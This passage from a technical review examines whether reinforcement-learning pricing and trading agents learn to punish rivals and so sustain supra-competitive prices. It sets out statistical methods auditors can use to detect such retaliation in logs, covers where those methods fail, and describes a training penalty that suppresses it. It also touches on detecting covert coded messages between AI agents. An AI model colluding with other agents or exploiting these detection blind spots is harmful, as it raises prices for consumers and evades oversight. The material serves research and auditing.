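Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each agent's responses with the one-period best reply and found only a weak relationship, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. This is little evidence of whether the agents punish deviations, because an agent playing a grim trigger would not follow the best-reply curve either. It would charge 1.473 whether the rival's last price was slightly or far below 1.925.

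Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules into the table by hand, and both worked as intended, so the table is large enough to hold such a rule. If the trained agents lack one, the cause is how they learned.

### Unfamiliar opponents and partners

An agent that had learned to keep its price high because undercutting brings retaliation might also do so against a different opponent that retaliates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their 2,048 frozen agents with a scripted grim trigger, starting from a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut the grim trigger, and cooperation never resumed. Across nine scripted opponents, the average price index was 0.155.

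The grim-trigger result shows that the agents have no general habit of keeping to a high price that an opponent is ready to defend, but it doesn't show that they could profitably undercut the partner they trained with. Until it undercuts, a frozen memory-one agent can't tell a grim trigger from an opponent that never retaliates, and it can't revise its policy afterwards. It also may not have encountered the starting price often during training.

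Rematching agents with new partners tests whether coordination depends on the individual agents or on the particular pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 new matches between their frozen agents and, like Eschenbaum and colleagues, found that rematched agents did not keep prices high. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below Nash in 7.4 per cent of the matches. The index fell to 0.138 even when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

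That last figure depends on the starting points, because it averages the final price over all 225 of them. Two agents that each held the same constant price with their old partners would also hold it with each other if they started there. They fail to return to it from the other starting points. Two grim triggers would deter undercutting but still score close to zero on this measure, because 224 of the 225 starting points lead them to the Nash price. Rematching is therefore a better test of how firms could come to coordinate than of deterrence within an established pair.

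Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new partners, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly as the agents adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit. Breaking up a pair may therefore lower prices only temporarily if the agents keep learning, though at one price change an hour, the tens of thousands of periods they needed to settle would take years.

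### Why one undercut loses and a longer deviation wins

The most direct way to test deterrence is to find the best deviation. Den Boer and colleagues studied a version of the market with only two prices, where each firm has just 16 memory-one policies, few enough to check them all. They found that Q-learners did not systematically learn collusive strategies, and that many of the high prices arose without such strategies. With 15 prices, each firm has more than 10²⁶⁴ policies, too many to list.

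Dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them, as it did for the rival with two states. If s is last period's pair of prices and f(s) the price that the frozen partner charges next, the value of the best plan from s is

V(s) = max over p of { π(p, f(s)) + δ V(p, f(s)) }

where π is the firm's profit for the period and (p, f(s)) becomes the next state. This gives 225 equations, one for each state. The best-response gain is the percentage by which V exceeds the discounted profit from the agent's own policy.

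Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 17.5 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents did so in only one pair.

Undercutting loses money in 92 per cent of pairs in the impulse-response test, which forces a single price and then returns the agent to its old policy. A deviation can still gain 17.5 per cent because the best plan also changes what the agent does next. The table gives a constructed example in the standard market. Both firms usually charge 1.925, and firm 2's policy is frozen.

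| Last prices (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 charges | Firm 1's learned policy charges | Firm 1's better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925, 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.66 |
| 1.66, 1.925 | 1.70 | 1.473 | 1.57 |
| 1.473, 1.70 | 1.473 | 1.473 | Not reached |
| 1.473, 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.925 | Not reached |
| 1.57, 1.70 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.66 |

In the impulse-response test, firm 1 undercuts and earns 0.412. Its learned policy then charges 1.473, which draws firm 2 into a price war, and firm 1 earns 0.310 and 0.223 before prices recover. Firm 1 gains 0.074 from the undercut but loses 0.129 in later discounted profit, so the undercut appears to be deterred.

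The better plan starts with the same undercut, but firm 1 then sets a price of 1.57, the best reply to firm 2's 1.70. Firm 2 goes back to 1.925, and firm 1 undercuts it again. Firm 1 earns 0.412 and 0.321 in alternate periods, which is worth 7.35 in total. That is 9 per cent more than the 6.75 from keeping to the high price, even though firm 2 responds to every undercut.

Most of the loss in the test came from firm 1's own low price after the undercut, much as with the self-punishing agents Courthoud found. The impulse-response test checks only departures from the usual prices, not departures after every possible history, so it misses firm 1's mistake one period later.

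In the trained pairs, a single undercut raised a firm's profit by about 0.035, or 11 per cent of the usual profit of roughly 0.32. A firm that could undercut in every period without any response would gain only that 11 per cent. To gain the 17.5 per cent that the best plan achieves, a firm must often get its partner to charge more than usual and then undercut that higher price.

These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that both agents played best responses on-path in about half of their pairs, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2 per cent. They concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little from exploiting the trained agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2 per cent as the gain from changing one price and then following the old policy. This fits Calvano and colleagues' statement that they solved a system of linear equations, because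 finding the best plan requires taking a maximum in every state, which makes the equations nonlinear. If Calvano and colleagues did calculate the full best response, the two studies conflict.

Part of the gap could also come from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods and reset play every 10,000. When they trained five more pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but their average gain is still far above 0.2 per cent.

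Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the unused profit to declining exploration. As the agents explore less, they visit only a few price pairs, and the table entries for the rest are based on a few early visits or none. Neither agent tries the sequences that would be profitable, so neither corrects its mistaken estimates.

They also tested a finer division of the same price range, which spreads the same exploration over more states. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but their agents trained until their policies were stable. An index of 0.24 means a price of about 1.58, which is also the best reply to a rival that picks its prices at random. The agents on the fine grid had probably learned little beyond how to price against an exploring rival, so the drop to 0.24 is better evidence about short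 training than about punishment.

For Q-learners with one period of memory, the learned response deters a firm that undercuts once and then returns to its old policy. It would not deter a firm that kept searching for a better policy. The calculation uses a complete copy of the partner's policy, so it is less clear how quickly a real firm would find the best plan.

### Punishment by neural networks

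Pai and colleagues reviewed pricing experiments up to late 2025 and concluded that only lookup-table Q-learners had shown credible punishment. Many studies with neural networks reported high prices without forcing an agent to deviate, or reported a price drop after a deviation without checking whether the deviation was profitable.

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) forced one seller to cut its price and measured the response. The sellers had a limited stock and 20 periods in which to sell it, like airlines selling seats on a flight. Sellers using deep Q-networks responded only slightly to the cut. Over the whole episode, the rival lost 0.2 per cent and the deviating seller broke even, so it had no incentive to deviate but little to deter it. Both sellers cut their prices near the end of the episode, when little time was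 left for retaliation.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests soft actor-critic agents, which use one network to choose prices and another to estimate the resulting profit. Their policies stay partly random so that they keep exploring. The agents saw only the previous period's prices but could charge any price in the range. After 50,000 periods, the profit index averaged about 0.30 across 100 pairs and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 43). In those cases, both agents charged low prices for one period and then raised them in small matching steps.

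The 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The share was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to Nash, and then fell to 29 per cent before rising again, so it doesn't track the learning of punishment. The effect of undercutting was also very small, ranging in the middle half of the tests from a loss of 0.17 per cent of one period's profit to a gain of 1.7 per cent. The typical loss in Calvano and colleagues' test was 60 to 80 per cent of one period's profit.

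One reason the amounts are small is that an agent with a profit index of 0.30 can gain only about 1 per cent in a period by undercutting, so a mild response is enough to cancel the gain. Of the undercuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another policy-gradient method, reached higher prices without punishment. They passed a profit index of 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever their rival did.

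The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from share trading. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) returned to their game in which two traders each sell 100 shares over ten periods. This time they trained the agents with PPO, again letting them read past prices and their own past trades. In all ten pairs, both traders had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium.

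Koulouris and Campajola looked for a profitable deviation before testing the response to it. They averaged the trained agents' trades into a fixed schedule and trained a new agent against it. The schedule could not react, and the new agent reduced its costs in every run. They then returned to the original frozen pairs of agents and forced one trader to copy the new agent's first trade. From the second period on, that trader followed its own policy again.

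The other trader responded by selling slightly more in periods 2 to 5 and less later on, which lowered the price while the forced trader still held most of its shares. To measure the effect, Koulouris and Campajola compared three costs for the forced trader:

- C_B, its cost without the deviation
- C₀, its cost if it deviates and the other trader keeps to its usual schedule
- C_R, its cost if it deviates and the other trader responds

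The deviation would gain G = C_B − C₀ without a response. The response causes a loss of H = C_R − C₀, which was larger than G in all 10,000 comparisons. This design is better than the original impulse-response test because it compares the same deviation with and without the rival's response, instead of counting everything that happens afterwards as punishment.

Counting every comparison overstates the evidence. Each pair played 500 test episodes for each choice of deviator, but the policies were deterministic and the market had almost no noise, so those episodes were practically identical. There were effectively 20 separate cases, all with the same result.

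The response also cost the punishing trader almost no more than its usual schedule would have. Koulouris and Campajola sampled other schedules and found some that would have earned that trader more and hurt the deviator less. They take this as a sign of punishment, though imperfect learning could produce the same result.

Their second check is whether the punishing trader changed the timing of its sales enough to cause the required loss. They measure the change as a total variation distance, which here is the fraction of its shares that it sold at a different time. This check adds no independent evidence, because they derive the minimum change from the same price formula that determines the costs, so any response with H above G passes automatically.

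Koulouris and Campajola also counted how often traders made a similar first trade during training. The number peaked around episode 18,000 and then declined, which they consider consistent with successful deterrence. But they also reduced the randomness of the agents' trades until episode 30,000, which alone would make unusual trades rarer.

The experiment doesn't show whether a different deviation would be profitable. Koulouris and Campajola tested a deviation only in the first trade, when the other trader has the most time to respond. A deviation in period 9 can't be punished, because both traders must sell whatever they have left in period 10. Koulouris and Campajola also trained the deviating agent against a schedule that could not react. In the pricing market, the 17.5 per cent gain came from the best plan against a partner that did react, and nobody has yet made the equivalent calculation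 for these traders.

### Applying the tests to recurrent policies

None of these experiments used a recurrent network. Most of the agents saw only last period's prices, and the share-trading agents processed their history with an attention mechanism. All but one of the tests can still be run on recurrent policies.

The exception is the single-attractor argument, which depends on a finite table of states. With two recurrent policies, the next prices depend on the last prices and on both hidden states, which can take a practically unlimited number of values. Play may therefore never repeat exactly, and a researcher can't check every starting point. The argument can also fail without hidden states when prices are continuous. In one run of soft actor-critic agents, prices returned to a high level after a small deviation but settled near Nash after a large one, so the return to high prices depended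 on the deviation that disturbed them.

Forced price changes work if the researcher handles the hidden states correctly. The researcher should save both hidden states just before the deviation and run two copies of the market from there, one with the deviation and one without. If the policies are random, both copies need the same random draws. The response may also depend on earlier undercuts, so the researcher should repeat the test at different times and shortly after other undercuts. A forced price rise is also worth testing, since a recurrent network can learn to distinguish it from a cut.

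Tests with scripted opponents reveal more about recurrent agents than about memory-one agents. A recurrent agent can learn about its opponent during a game, as those trained by Weis and colleagues did, so its behaviour after the first retaliation shows whether it has recognised a punisher. Researchers can also rematch agents with new partners, but they have to choose whether to reset the agents' hidden states or carry them over from the old partnerships, and this choice may affect the results.

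Networks trained against a rival that never reacts would be a better baseline here than random policies, because they have learned to set prices but have had no reason to learn to punish. An untrained network may charge nearly the same price whatever it sees, in which case its price returns immediately after any disturbance.

Instead of using dynamic programming, the researcher can train a new recurrent agent against the frozen policy. If the new agent earns more than the old partner did, the frozen policy does not deter every profitable deviation, and the extra profit estimates a lower bound on the best-response gain. If it does not earn more, the search may have been too weak, so the researcher should repeat it with different learning methods and starting points, including the old partner's policy.

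## Measuring dependence on past actions in a log

Suppose a log covers 10,000 periods of the standard market and both firms charged 1.925 in every one. The firms may have been playing grim triggers, ready to start a price war after the first undercut, or running policies that charge 1.925 whatever happens. Both pairs of policies would leave identical logs, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

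To measure a reaction, an auditor needs a log in which a firm departed from the usual pattern. Exploration is the best source of departures because the program picks those prices at random, but it becomes rarer over time. In the simulations of Sivachandran and Paleja, the chance of a random price in period t is about e^(−0.000004t), which is 1.8 per cent after one million periods and 0.03 per cent after two million. Errors, such as a price feed that fails for an hour, can serve the same purpose. Cost and demand shocks move prices more often, but they may move both firms' prices at once. A new seller exposes existing firms to unfamiliar prices, but it also changes demand for their products and may lead them to retrain.

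The better two players coordinate, the less evidence their log contains about whether their cooperation depends on past actions. Only rounds that follow a defection can show whether a player's cooperation is conditional. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the language model GPT-5.2 or against each other. When people played the AI without talking to it, 46.5 per cent of rounds followed a defection. When they could chat with it, cooperation rose and the share fell to about 16 per cent. An auditor could easily find a far smaller share in a log from two well-trained pricing programs.

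### Comparing prices after undercuts and after compliance

When the log does contain undercuts, the simplest method is to compare the other firm's next price in two situations. Let D be the distribution of firm 2's price after firm 1 undercut, and C its distribution after firm 1 kept to the pattern. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ × Σ |D(p) − C(p)|, summed over all prices p

If firm 2 ignores firm 1, d is 0. If firm 2 uses the one-period punishment, it always charges 1.473 after an undercut and 1.925 otherwise, so d is 1.

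Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a punishment that deters undercutting cannot have a distance arbitrarily close to zero. Their argument runs as follows. In any one period, a switch from C to D can lower firm 1's expected profit by at most d × (r_max − r_min), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest profits possible in a period. If the switch lasted for ever, the discounted loss would be at most d × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − δ). A punishment that costs firm 1 a total of Δ therefore requires

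d ≥ (1 − δ)Δ / (r_max − r_min)

Part of firm 1's loss during a price war comes from its own low price, so the proof isolates firm 2's contribution by assuming that firm 1 keeps charging the high price while firm 2 punishes. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, joining the price war is firm 1's best reply, so firm 1 would lose at least as much by refusing to join. Firm 2's change of behaviour alone can therefore cause a loss of Δ or more.

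In the standard duopoly at a discount factor of 0.95, the one-period punishment costs firm 1 a profit of 0.1146 in the next period. On the 15-price grid, profits range from about 0.091 to 0.427. The bound is

d ≥ 0.05 × 0.1146 / 0.336 ≈ 0.017

The actual distance is 1, nearly 60 times larger than the bound. The bound is low because the proof allows the response to last forever, and tiny changes in every future period can add up to the same loss as a complete change in one period. The factor 1 − δ also pushes the bound towards zero as firms become more patient.

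Sivachandran and Paleja discount next period's profit when they define future profit, but not in their proof. Using the discounted loss, 0.109, lowers the bound to 0.016. The difference is small here but would matter for impatient firms. Sivachandran and Paleja also describe Δ as the loss in a period when the incentive condition binds, meaning that the gain from undercutting equals the discounted loss. Here the gain is 0.0742, less than the discounted loss, so the condition holds but doesn't bind. The bound is still valid because the proof needs only a positive loss. An auditor who doesn't know the punishment can use the gain to find the smallest loss that would deter an undercut, 0.0742/0.95 = 0.078, which gives a bound of about 0.012.

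The result applies to two players with finite action sets, a deterministic cooperative pattern, and fixed policies that respond to a finite summary of the past. It also assumes that the policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, a condition that almost none of the pairs trained by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could meet. Without that assumption, firm 1's own low prices could cause its entire loss of profit while firm 2's distance stays at zero.

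A large distance also does not establish that a firm is punishing anyone. A lookup table filled at random from 15 prices will respond differently to a given undercut than to the usual prices 14 times out of 15. In those cases the distance is 1 without any learning.

### Estimating the distance from counts

In a real log, an auditor has to estimate D and C from a limited number of observations. Here is a constructed example, in which firm 1's log marks 20 undercuts as random exploration and the auditor compares them with 400 ordinary periods:

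| Firm 1's last price | Firm 2 charges below 1.60 | 1.60 to 1.85 | Above 1.85 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random undercut | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 1.925 | 12 | 28 | 360 | 400 |

The shares are 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 after an undercut, and 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90 after compliance. The distance is half of 0.62 + 0.13 + 0.75, which is 0.75. Only the share of high prices falls after an undercut, so the distance also equals 0.90 − 0.15, and we can use a standard interval for the difference between two proportions. At 95 per cent, it runs from about 0.54 to 0.85. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 undercuts, so another thousand periods without undercuts would hardly narrow the interval.

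This interval treats the observations as independent. If several undercuts happened during one price war, they carry less information than the same number of independent undercuts, and the auditor should resample whole stretches of the log instead of single periods. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) similarly resamples complete market sessions, and then the turns within them, when testing whether AI agents react to coded messages.

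Small samples also make the distance look too large. Suppose firm 2 ignores firm 1 and picks each of 15 prices with equal probability. With 20 observations after undercuts and a very large number after compliance, the estimated distance would still average about 0.34, because 20 prices can't spread evenly over 15 values. With 200 undercuts it would average about 0.11. Grouping prices, as in the table, reduces the problem, and shuffling the table's labels gives an average distance of about 0.08.

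Denamganaï measures this noise by comparing two sets of replies to the same unaltered message, then subtracts it from the estimate. An auditor with a log can similarly compare 20 randomly chosen ordinary periods with the rest. Denamganaï also explains that total variation suits small samples better than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, because the estimated divergence is infinite if an action appears in one sample and never in the other.

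These figures make the theoretical bound a poor threshold for an audit. If firm 2 charges a low price in half of all ordinary periods, detecting an increase of 0.017 with 80 per cent probability would take about 6,800 undercuts. A punishment that works mainly through one sharp response is much easier to detect. The auditor should therefore report the estimated distance with its interval, and use the bound only to argue that a punishment of a certain strength would have produced a larger distance.

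### Misclassified deviations

To sort the periods, an auditor has to decide which prices count as undercuts, which may not be obvious from the log. If every price other than 1.925 is counted as an undercut, that includes firm 1's low price during a one-period punishment, which firm 2 follows with a high price. Firm 2 then follows half of the counted undercuts with a low price and half with a high one, so the measured distance drops from 1 to 0.5.

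If firm 2's price depends only on whether it is cooperating or punishing, Sivachandran and Paleja's proof gives the exact effect:

measured distance = (1 − w_D − w_C) × true distance

Here w_D is the share of supposed deviations that belong to cooperation, and w_C is the share of supposed compliance that belongs to punishment. In the example, w_D is 0.5 and w_C is 0. If both were 0.1, a true distance of 1 would be measured as 0.8.

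Misclassification lowers their guaranteed lower bound much more, by twice the error rate, so a bound of 0.017 reaches zero once about 9 in 1,000 observations are misclassified. For strong responses, the formula above is the better guide.

Sivachandran and Paleja suggest three ways to identify deviations. An auditor can compare each action with a known cooperative pattern, check whether an action could ever earn more than the one-period Nash profit, or look for periods in which one agent out-earned the others by an unusual amount. In their pricing experiments, they use a simpler rule that flags any price below the median of recent prices. This rule is convenient for training, but it is crude for an audit because some prices will usually fall below the median even if no agent has undercut the others.

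### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja use the distance to prevent punishment as well as to detect it. Their training method, CURB, subtracts a penalty from each agent's reward:

reward for learning = profit − λ × estimated distance

The estimate comes from the last 500 periods, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty alone could still leave two agents charging the monopoly price without any threat of retaliation. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to training, in which an agent undercuts its rivals and they don't retaliate.

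In the standard duopoly, the average profit index was 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with λ at 0.2, over 20 runs each. The penalty alone reduced the index only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three firms, the index came close to zero only with λ raised to 0.5. CURB also lowered prices among deep Q-networks. When Sivachandran and Paleja forced one agent to undercut, a rival with ordinary training lowered its price too, but a rival trained with the penalty did not react.

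Their theorem guarantees that a strong enough penalty leaves no equilibrium with retaliation. For the one-period punishment, however, this requires a λ of nearly 60 on the scale of their experiments, about 300 times the value that worked, so the theorem doesn't explain the results. The invented experiences also use profits calculated from the demand formula, which a real firm would have to estimate. And CURB works only if a firm chooses to train its software this way or a regulator requires it to.

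### Predicting the next price from the rival's history

The comparison of D and C covers only one period of history. A recurrent policy may respond after a delay, or only after several undercuts, so the auditor needs a method that can use a longer history. The auditor can build two models that predict firm 2's next price, one using only firm 2's past prices and the other using both firms' past prices. If the second model predicts better, firm 1's past prices contain information about firm 2's next price that firm 2's own past prices lack.

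The average improvement per period is

(1/T) × Σₜ log₂ [ P_both(p₂,ₜ) / P_own(p₂,ₜ) ]

where each P is the probability that a model gave to the price firm 2 actually charged, and T is the number of periods. With perfect models and unlimited data, this equals the conditional mutual information between firm 2's next price and firm 1's past, given firm 2's own past. For time series the usual name is transfer entropy, and the unit is the bit.

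In the one-period punishment example, if firm 1 undercuts in 5 per cent of ordinary periods, the transfer entropy from firm 1 to firm 2 is about 0.27 bits per period. Firm 1's last price adds this information because it predicts when a punishment will start, whereas firm 2's own last price predicts only when one will end. If firm 1 undercuts only once in 1,000 ordinary periods, the transfer entropy falls to 0.011 bits, although firm 2 responds to each undercut exactly as before. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases. Transfer entropy depends on both the strength of the response and the frequency of deviations, so a low value may mean only that the firms rarely deviated.

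Longer punishments don't necessarily raise the measured dependence of firm 2's prices on firm 1's past prices. During a four-period price war, firm 2's own recent prices already predict that the war will continue, so firm 1's past prices mainly help predict the first period. Under a grim trigger, punishment never ends, so the switch to punishment happens only once in the entire log.

Direct counting needs a very long log unless there are few prices and memory is short. With 15 prices, an auditor has to estimate 3,375 frequencies for one period of memory and about 760,000 for two. Even with one period of memory, if both firms chose evenly and independently among the 15 prices, the estimated transfer entropy from a log of 10,000 periods would be roughly 0.2 bits instead of zero, almost as much as the real dependence in the first example.

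A recurrent network can serve as the predictor instead. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained an LSTM, a gated network similar to the GRU, on 8,257 records of people playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each record held nine actions by both players. A network with two layers of five units had a mean squared error of 0.12 on held-out records, compared with 0.18 for an autoregression, which predicts from a weighted sum of past actions. The autoregression is a more useful comparison than logistic regression, which scored 0.75, worse than guessing one half every time if actions are coded as 0 and 1. The results show that small networks can predict play, but they don't measure how much players respond to each other, because Lin and colleagues didn't train a version without the opponent's actions.

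Models this flexible must be compared on held-out data, because the larger model can always fit the training data at least as well as the smaller one. With a single price log, the auditor should train on an earlier stretch and test on a later one, leaving a gap between them. A random split of individual periods would put parts of the same price war in both the training and test data.

Using the wrong number of lags can hide dependence or make it appear where there is none. If the model includes only one past period and firm 2 waits two periods before retaliating, the model may miss the response. If it includes too little of firm 2's own past, it may attribute to firm 1 a pattern that firm 2 produces alone. For example, when two shops both run a sale every Saturday, one shop's past prices can help predict the other's, but they add nothing once the model includes the day of the week or the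 other shop's own previous seven daily prices. The auditor should choose the number of lags on the training data and then keep it fixed, because trying ten lengths and reporting the one with the strongest result would find dependence in many logs that have none.

### Testing significance when policies drift

Even on held-out data, a small improvement may be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an improvement at least as large. The auditor shuffles the order of firm 1's prices, which breaks any link with firm 2, and recalculates the transfer entropy. After doing this 200 times, the auditor checks whether the real value exceeds nearly all the values from the shuffled data.

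This test fails badly if both agents are still learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired learning agents from separate 12,000-round runs, so neither could have influenced the other, and tested each pair for transfer entropy. A sound test should have flagged about 5 per cent of the pairs.

| Test | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination race, four learners |
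|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole series | 100% | Not reported | 99.95% |
| Shift the whole series in time | 100% | Not reported | 98.2% |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.8% | 5.5% |

The false alarms arise because all the agents explored a lot at first and less later. An agent's action therefore partly indicates whether the round was early or late, which helps predict the other agent's action. Shuffling the whole series removes this information, so the original pair looks unusual by comparison. Giving the agents different exploration schedules didn't help. Even when exploration was constant from the start, 23.5 per cent of pairs still produced false alarms, because learning itself changes behaviour over time.

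Shuffling within short blocks keeps the slow drift and removes only the order of events inside each block. In a price log, for example, prices could be shuffled within each week but never between weeks. Block shuffling doesn't always bring false alarms down to the intended rate, as the results for four learners in the social dilemma show. The auditor should also split the log wherever the model version changes.

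Papadopoulos and Psannis checked that the block method could still find real links by making one agent copy the other's last action with a small probability. The method detected the link in 82.5 per cent of pairs when the probability was 0.04 and in 39.5 per cent when it was 0.02. Dropping the early rounds instead detected it in 48.5 and 26.5 per cent of pairs, respectively. But dropping the early rounds worked better when the influence changed slowly over the run, because shuffling within blocks leaves slow changes in place and treats them as background. For the same reason, the block method could miss a punishment that takes longer than a block to build up.

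These detection rates are encouraging, but the agents had only two actions and the logs were long. If agents set one price an hour, a log of 12,000 rounds would take more than 16 months to collect. In a small trial with continuous actions, the block method flagged 4 of 40 unconnected pairs, but 40 pairs are too few to measure its error rate precisely.

Even a valid shuffle can't correct a biased selection of cases. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page close together in time on a German wiki where thousands of AI agents had posted messages. The first version of the analysis kept only pairs of edits by different agents. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore supported the hypothesis, and the test returned a p-value of 0.0005, as it would have whatever the agents had done. When Murtuza selected pairs regardless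 of which agents made them, the result reversed, and edits close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. An auditor who collects only undercuts that preceded a price war and then tests for retaliation would make the same mistake.

### Fitting strategies to the log

A significant transfer entropy shows that firm 1's past helps predict firm 2's price, but not how firm 2 responds. Experimental economists describe such responses with the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The method starts with a short list of strategies, such as tit-for-tat and the grim trigger, and estimates which ones best explain what each player did.

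The method allows for mistakes. A player using strategy k follows it with probability 1 − γ in each round and does the opposite with probability γ. If the strategy correctly predicts m of a player's n actions, the likelihood of the record is

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m)

With many players, the method chooses γ and the share π_k of players using each strategy to maximise

Σ over players of ln [ Σₖ πₖ P(record | k) ]

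An auditor can apply this to prices by sorting them into high and low. Suppose firm 1 charges H H H L L H H H over eight periods, and firm 2 charges H H H H L H H H. Firm 1 undercuts in period 4, both firms charge the low price in period 5, and both then return to the high price. With γ at 0.05, four candidate strategies for firm 2 compare as follows:

| Strategy | Firm 2's prices it predicts correctly | Likelihood |
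|---|---|---|
| One-period punishment | 8 of 8 | 0.663 |
| Grim trigger with one period of memory | 7 of 8 | 0.035 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7 of 8 | 0.035 |
| Always high | 7 of 8 | 0.035 |

A single undercut makes the one-period punishment strategy 19 times as likely as each alternative. If firm 1 had never undercut, all four strategies would have predicted every price correctly, so we could not have used the log to tell them apart.

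Anwar and Georgalos found a subtler version of this problem. They fitted six strategies to GPT-5.2's play and estimated a 90 per cent share of tit-for-tat when people could not chat with it. When people could chat before each game, the estimated tit-for-tat share fell to 47 per cent and grim trigger accounted for 43 per cent. Yet the model's observed behaviour changed little, and it opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten in every version. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the different estimates to the different histories the model faced. An auditor who compares two pricing programs in different markets could likewise mistake a difference between the markets for a difference between the programs.

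The method also depends on the list including the strategies the agents use. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, applied it to Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Some played tit-for-tat, as people often do, but others played a strategy people rarely use, win-stay, lose-shift, which is the two-action version of the one-period punishment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning pricing algorithm that learned the same strategy. Kasberger and colleagues also found agents with a previously undocumented strategy, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. A list based on human experiments would have omitted this strategy, and the method would have misclassified those agents as playing the closest strategy on the list.

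The training setup also affects the list. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners hardly ever used the grim trigger when the same two agents trained together throughout. When agents changed partners within larger groups, the grim trigger became common and the undocumented strategy disappeared.

For a recurrent policy, the auditor can add punishments of different lengths and automata that respond only after several undercuts to the list, but each addition makes it easier to fit noise. Anwar and Georgalos kept to six strategies because their games were short, although an earlier study had used 24. An auditor may be able to use more strategies if the firm runs the same software on thousands of products, since each product's log can count as a separate player. But no short list can represent a policy that keeps learning about its opponent during a game, as the GRU agents trained by Weis and colleagues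 did.

A fitted strategy is still useful when the fit is good, because it predicts what the agent would do after a deviation. The auditor can put that prediction into the incentive condition and calculate whether undercutting would have increased the agent's profit.

### Dependence without collusion

Common shocks, such as the shared wholesale price in Harrington's example, are the most serious source of error for all these methods. If one shop passes on each wholesale price change a day later than another, the total variation distance can reach 1, the faster shop's history improves predictions of the slower shop's price, and tit-for-tat fits the log perfectly.

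If the log includes wholesale prices, the auditor can compare only periods with the same recent prices, or give those prices to both prediction models. The auditor can do the same with stock levels, holidays and other shared inputs, but not with inputs missing from the log. Papadopoulos and Psannis acknowledge this problem in their experiment, where the agents in each run saw the same public signal. Their test recovered almost every link that ran through the signal, but it could not distinguish influence between two agents from a reaction to the signal.

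When firm 1's program cuts its price by drawing a new one at random, that choice cannot depend on wholesale costs or expected demand. Any systematic change in firm 2's next price must then be a response to the cut or to its effects, for example on firm 2's sales. Twenty cuts flagged in the log as random exploration may therefore be better evidence than 2,000 unexplained ones.

A firm that does respond to its rival's past prices may still be competing normally. For example, a firm might always charge the one-period best reply to its rival's last price. In the standard market, it charges 1.66 after the rival charged 1.925, and about 1.55 after the rival charged 1.66. The distance between these responses is 1, yet two such firms would undercut each other until they reached the Nash price of 1.473. The auditor therefore has to check that prices were above the competitive level and that the response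 went beyond what a firm would do to protect its profit in the current period.

Price matching is harder to classify. A shop may match its rival's discounts to keep its own customers or to discourage the rival from discounting, and either way the rival gains less from a discount. The two motives can produce the same log, but an auditor can measure how much the rival loses from being matched.

Price cycles also create dependence. When sellers repeatedly undercut each other by a small step and then return to a high price, each one's last price closely predicts the other's next price, whether or not either is punishing the other. The undocumented strategy that Kasberger and colleagues found is an extreme case. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each defects after its partner cooperated and cooperates after its partner defected. The distance is again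 1, but the response is the opposite of punishment. For this reason, Sivachandran and Paleja's detector ignores cases where an agent charges more after a low rival price than after a high one.

Learning alone can look like retaliation, as when two learners without memory abandon a high price one after the other. An auditor who assumes the policies stayed fixed throughout the log would mistake the second price cut for a response to the first.

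The opposite error occurs with self-punishing agents, such as those Courthoud trained, which react only to their own past prices. The total variation distance and the transfer entropy between the agents are both zero, no matter how many undercuts the log contains.

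## Testing logged prices for forgone profit

From a log of 10,000 periods at 1.925, an auditor who knows the demand formula can tell that both firms gave up profit. In every period, either firm could have earned 22 per cent more by cutting its price to 1.66. An auditor would not expect a firm that was competing for customers to pass up that gain 10,000 times. The log can't show whether either firm would have punished an undercut.

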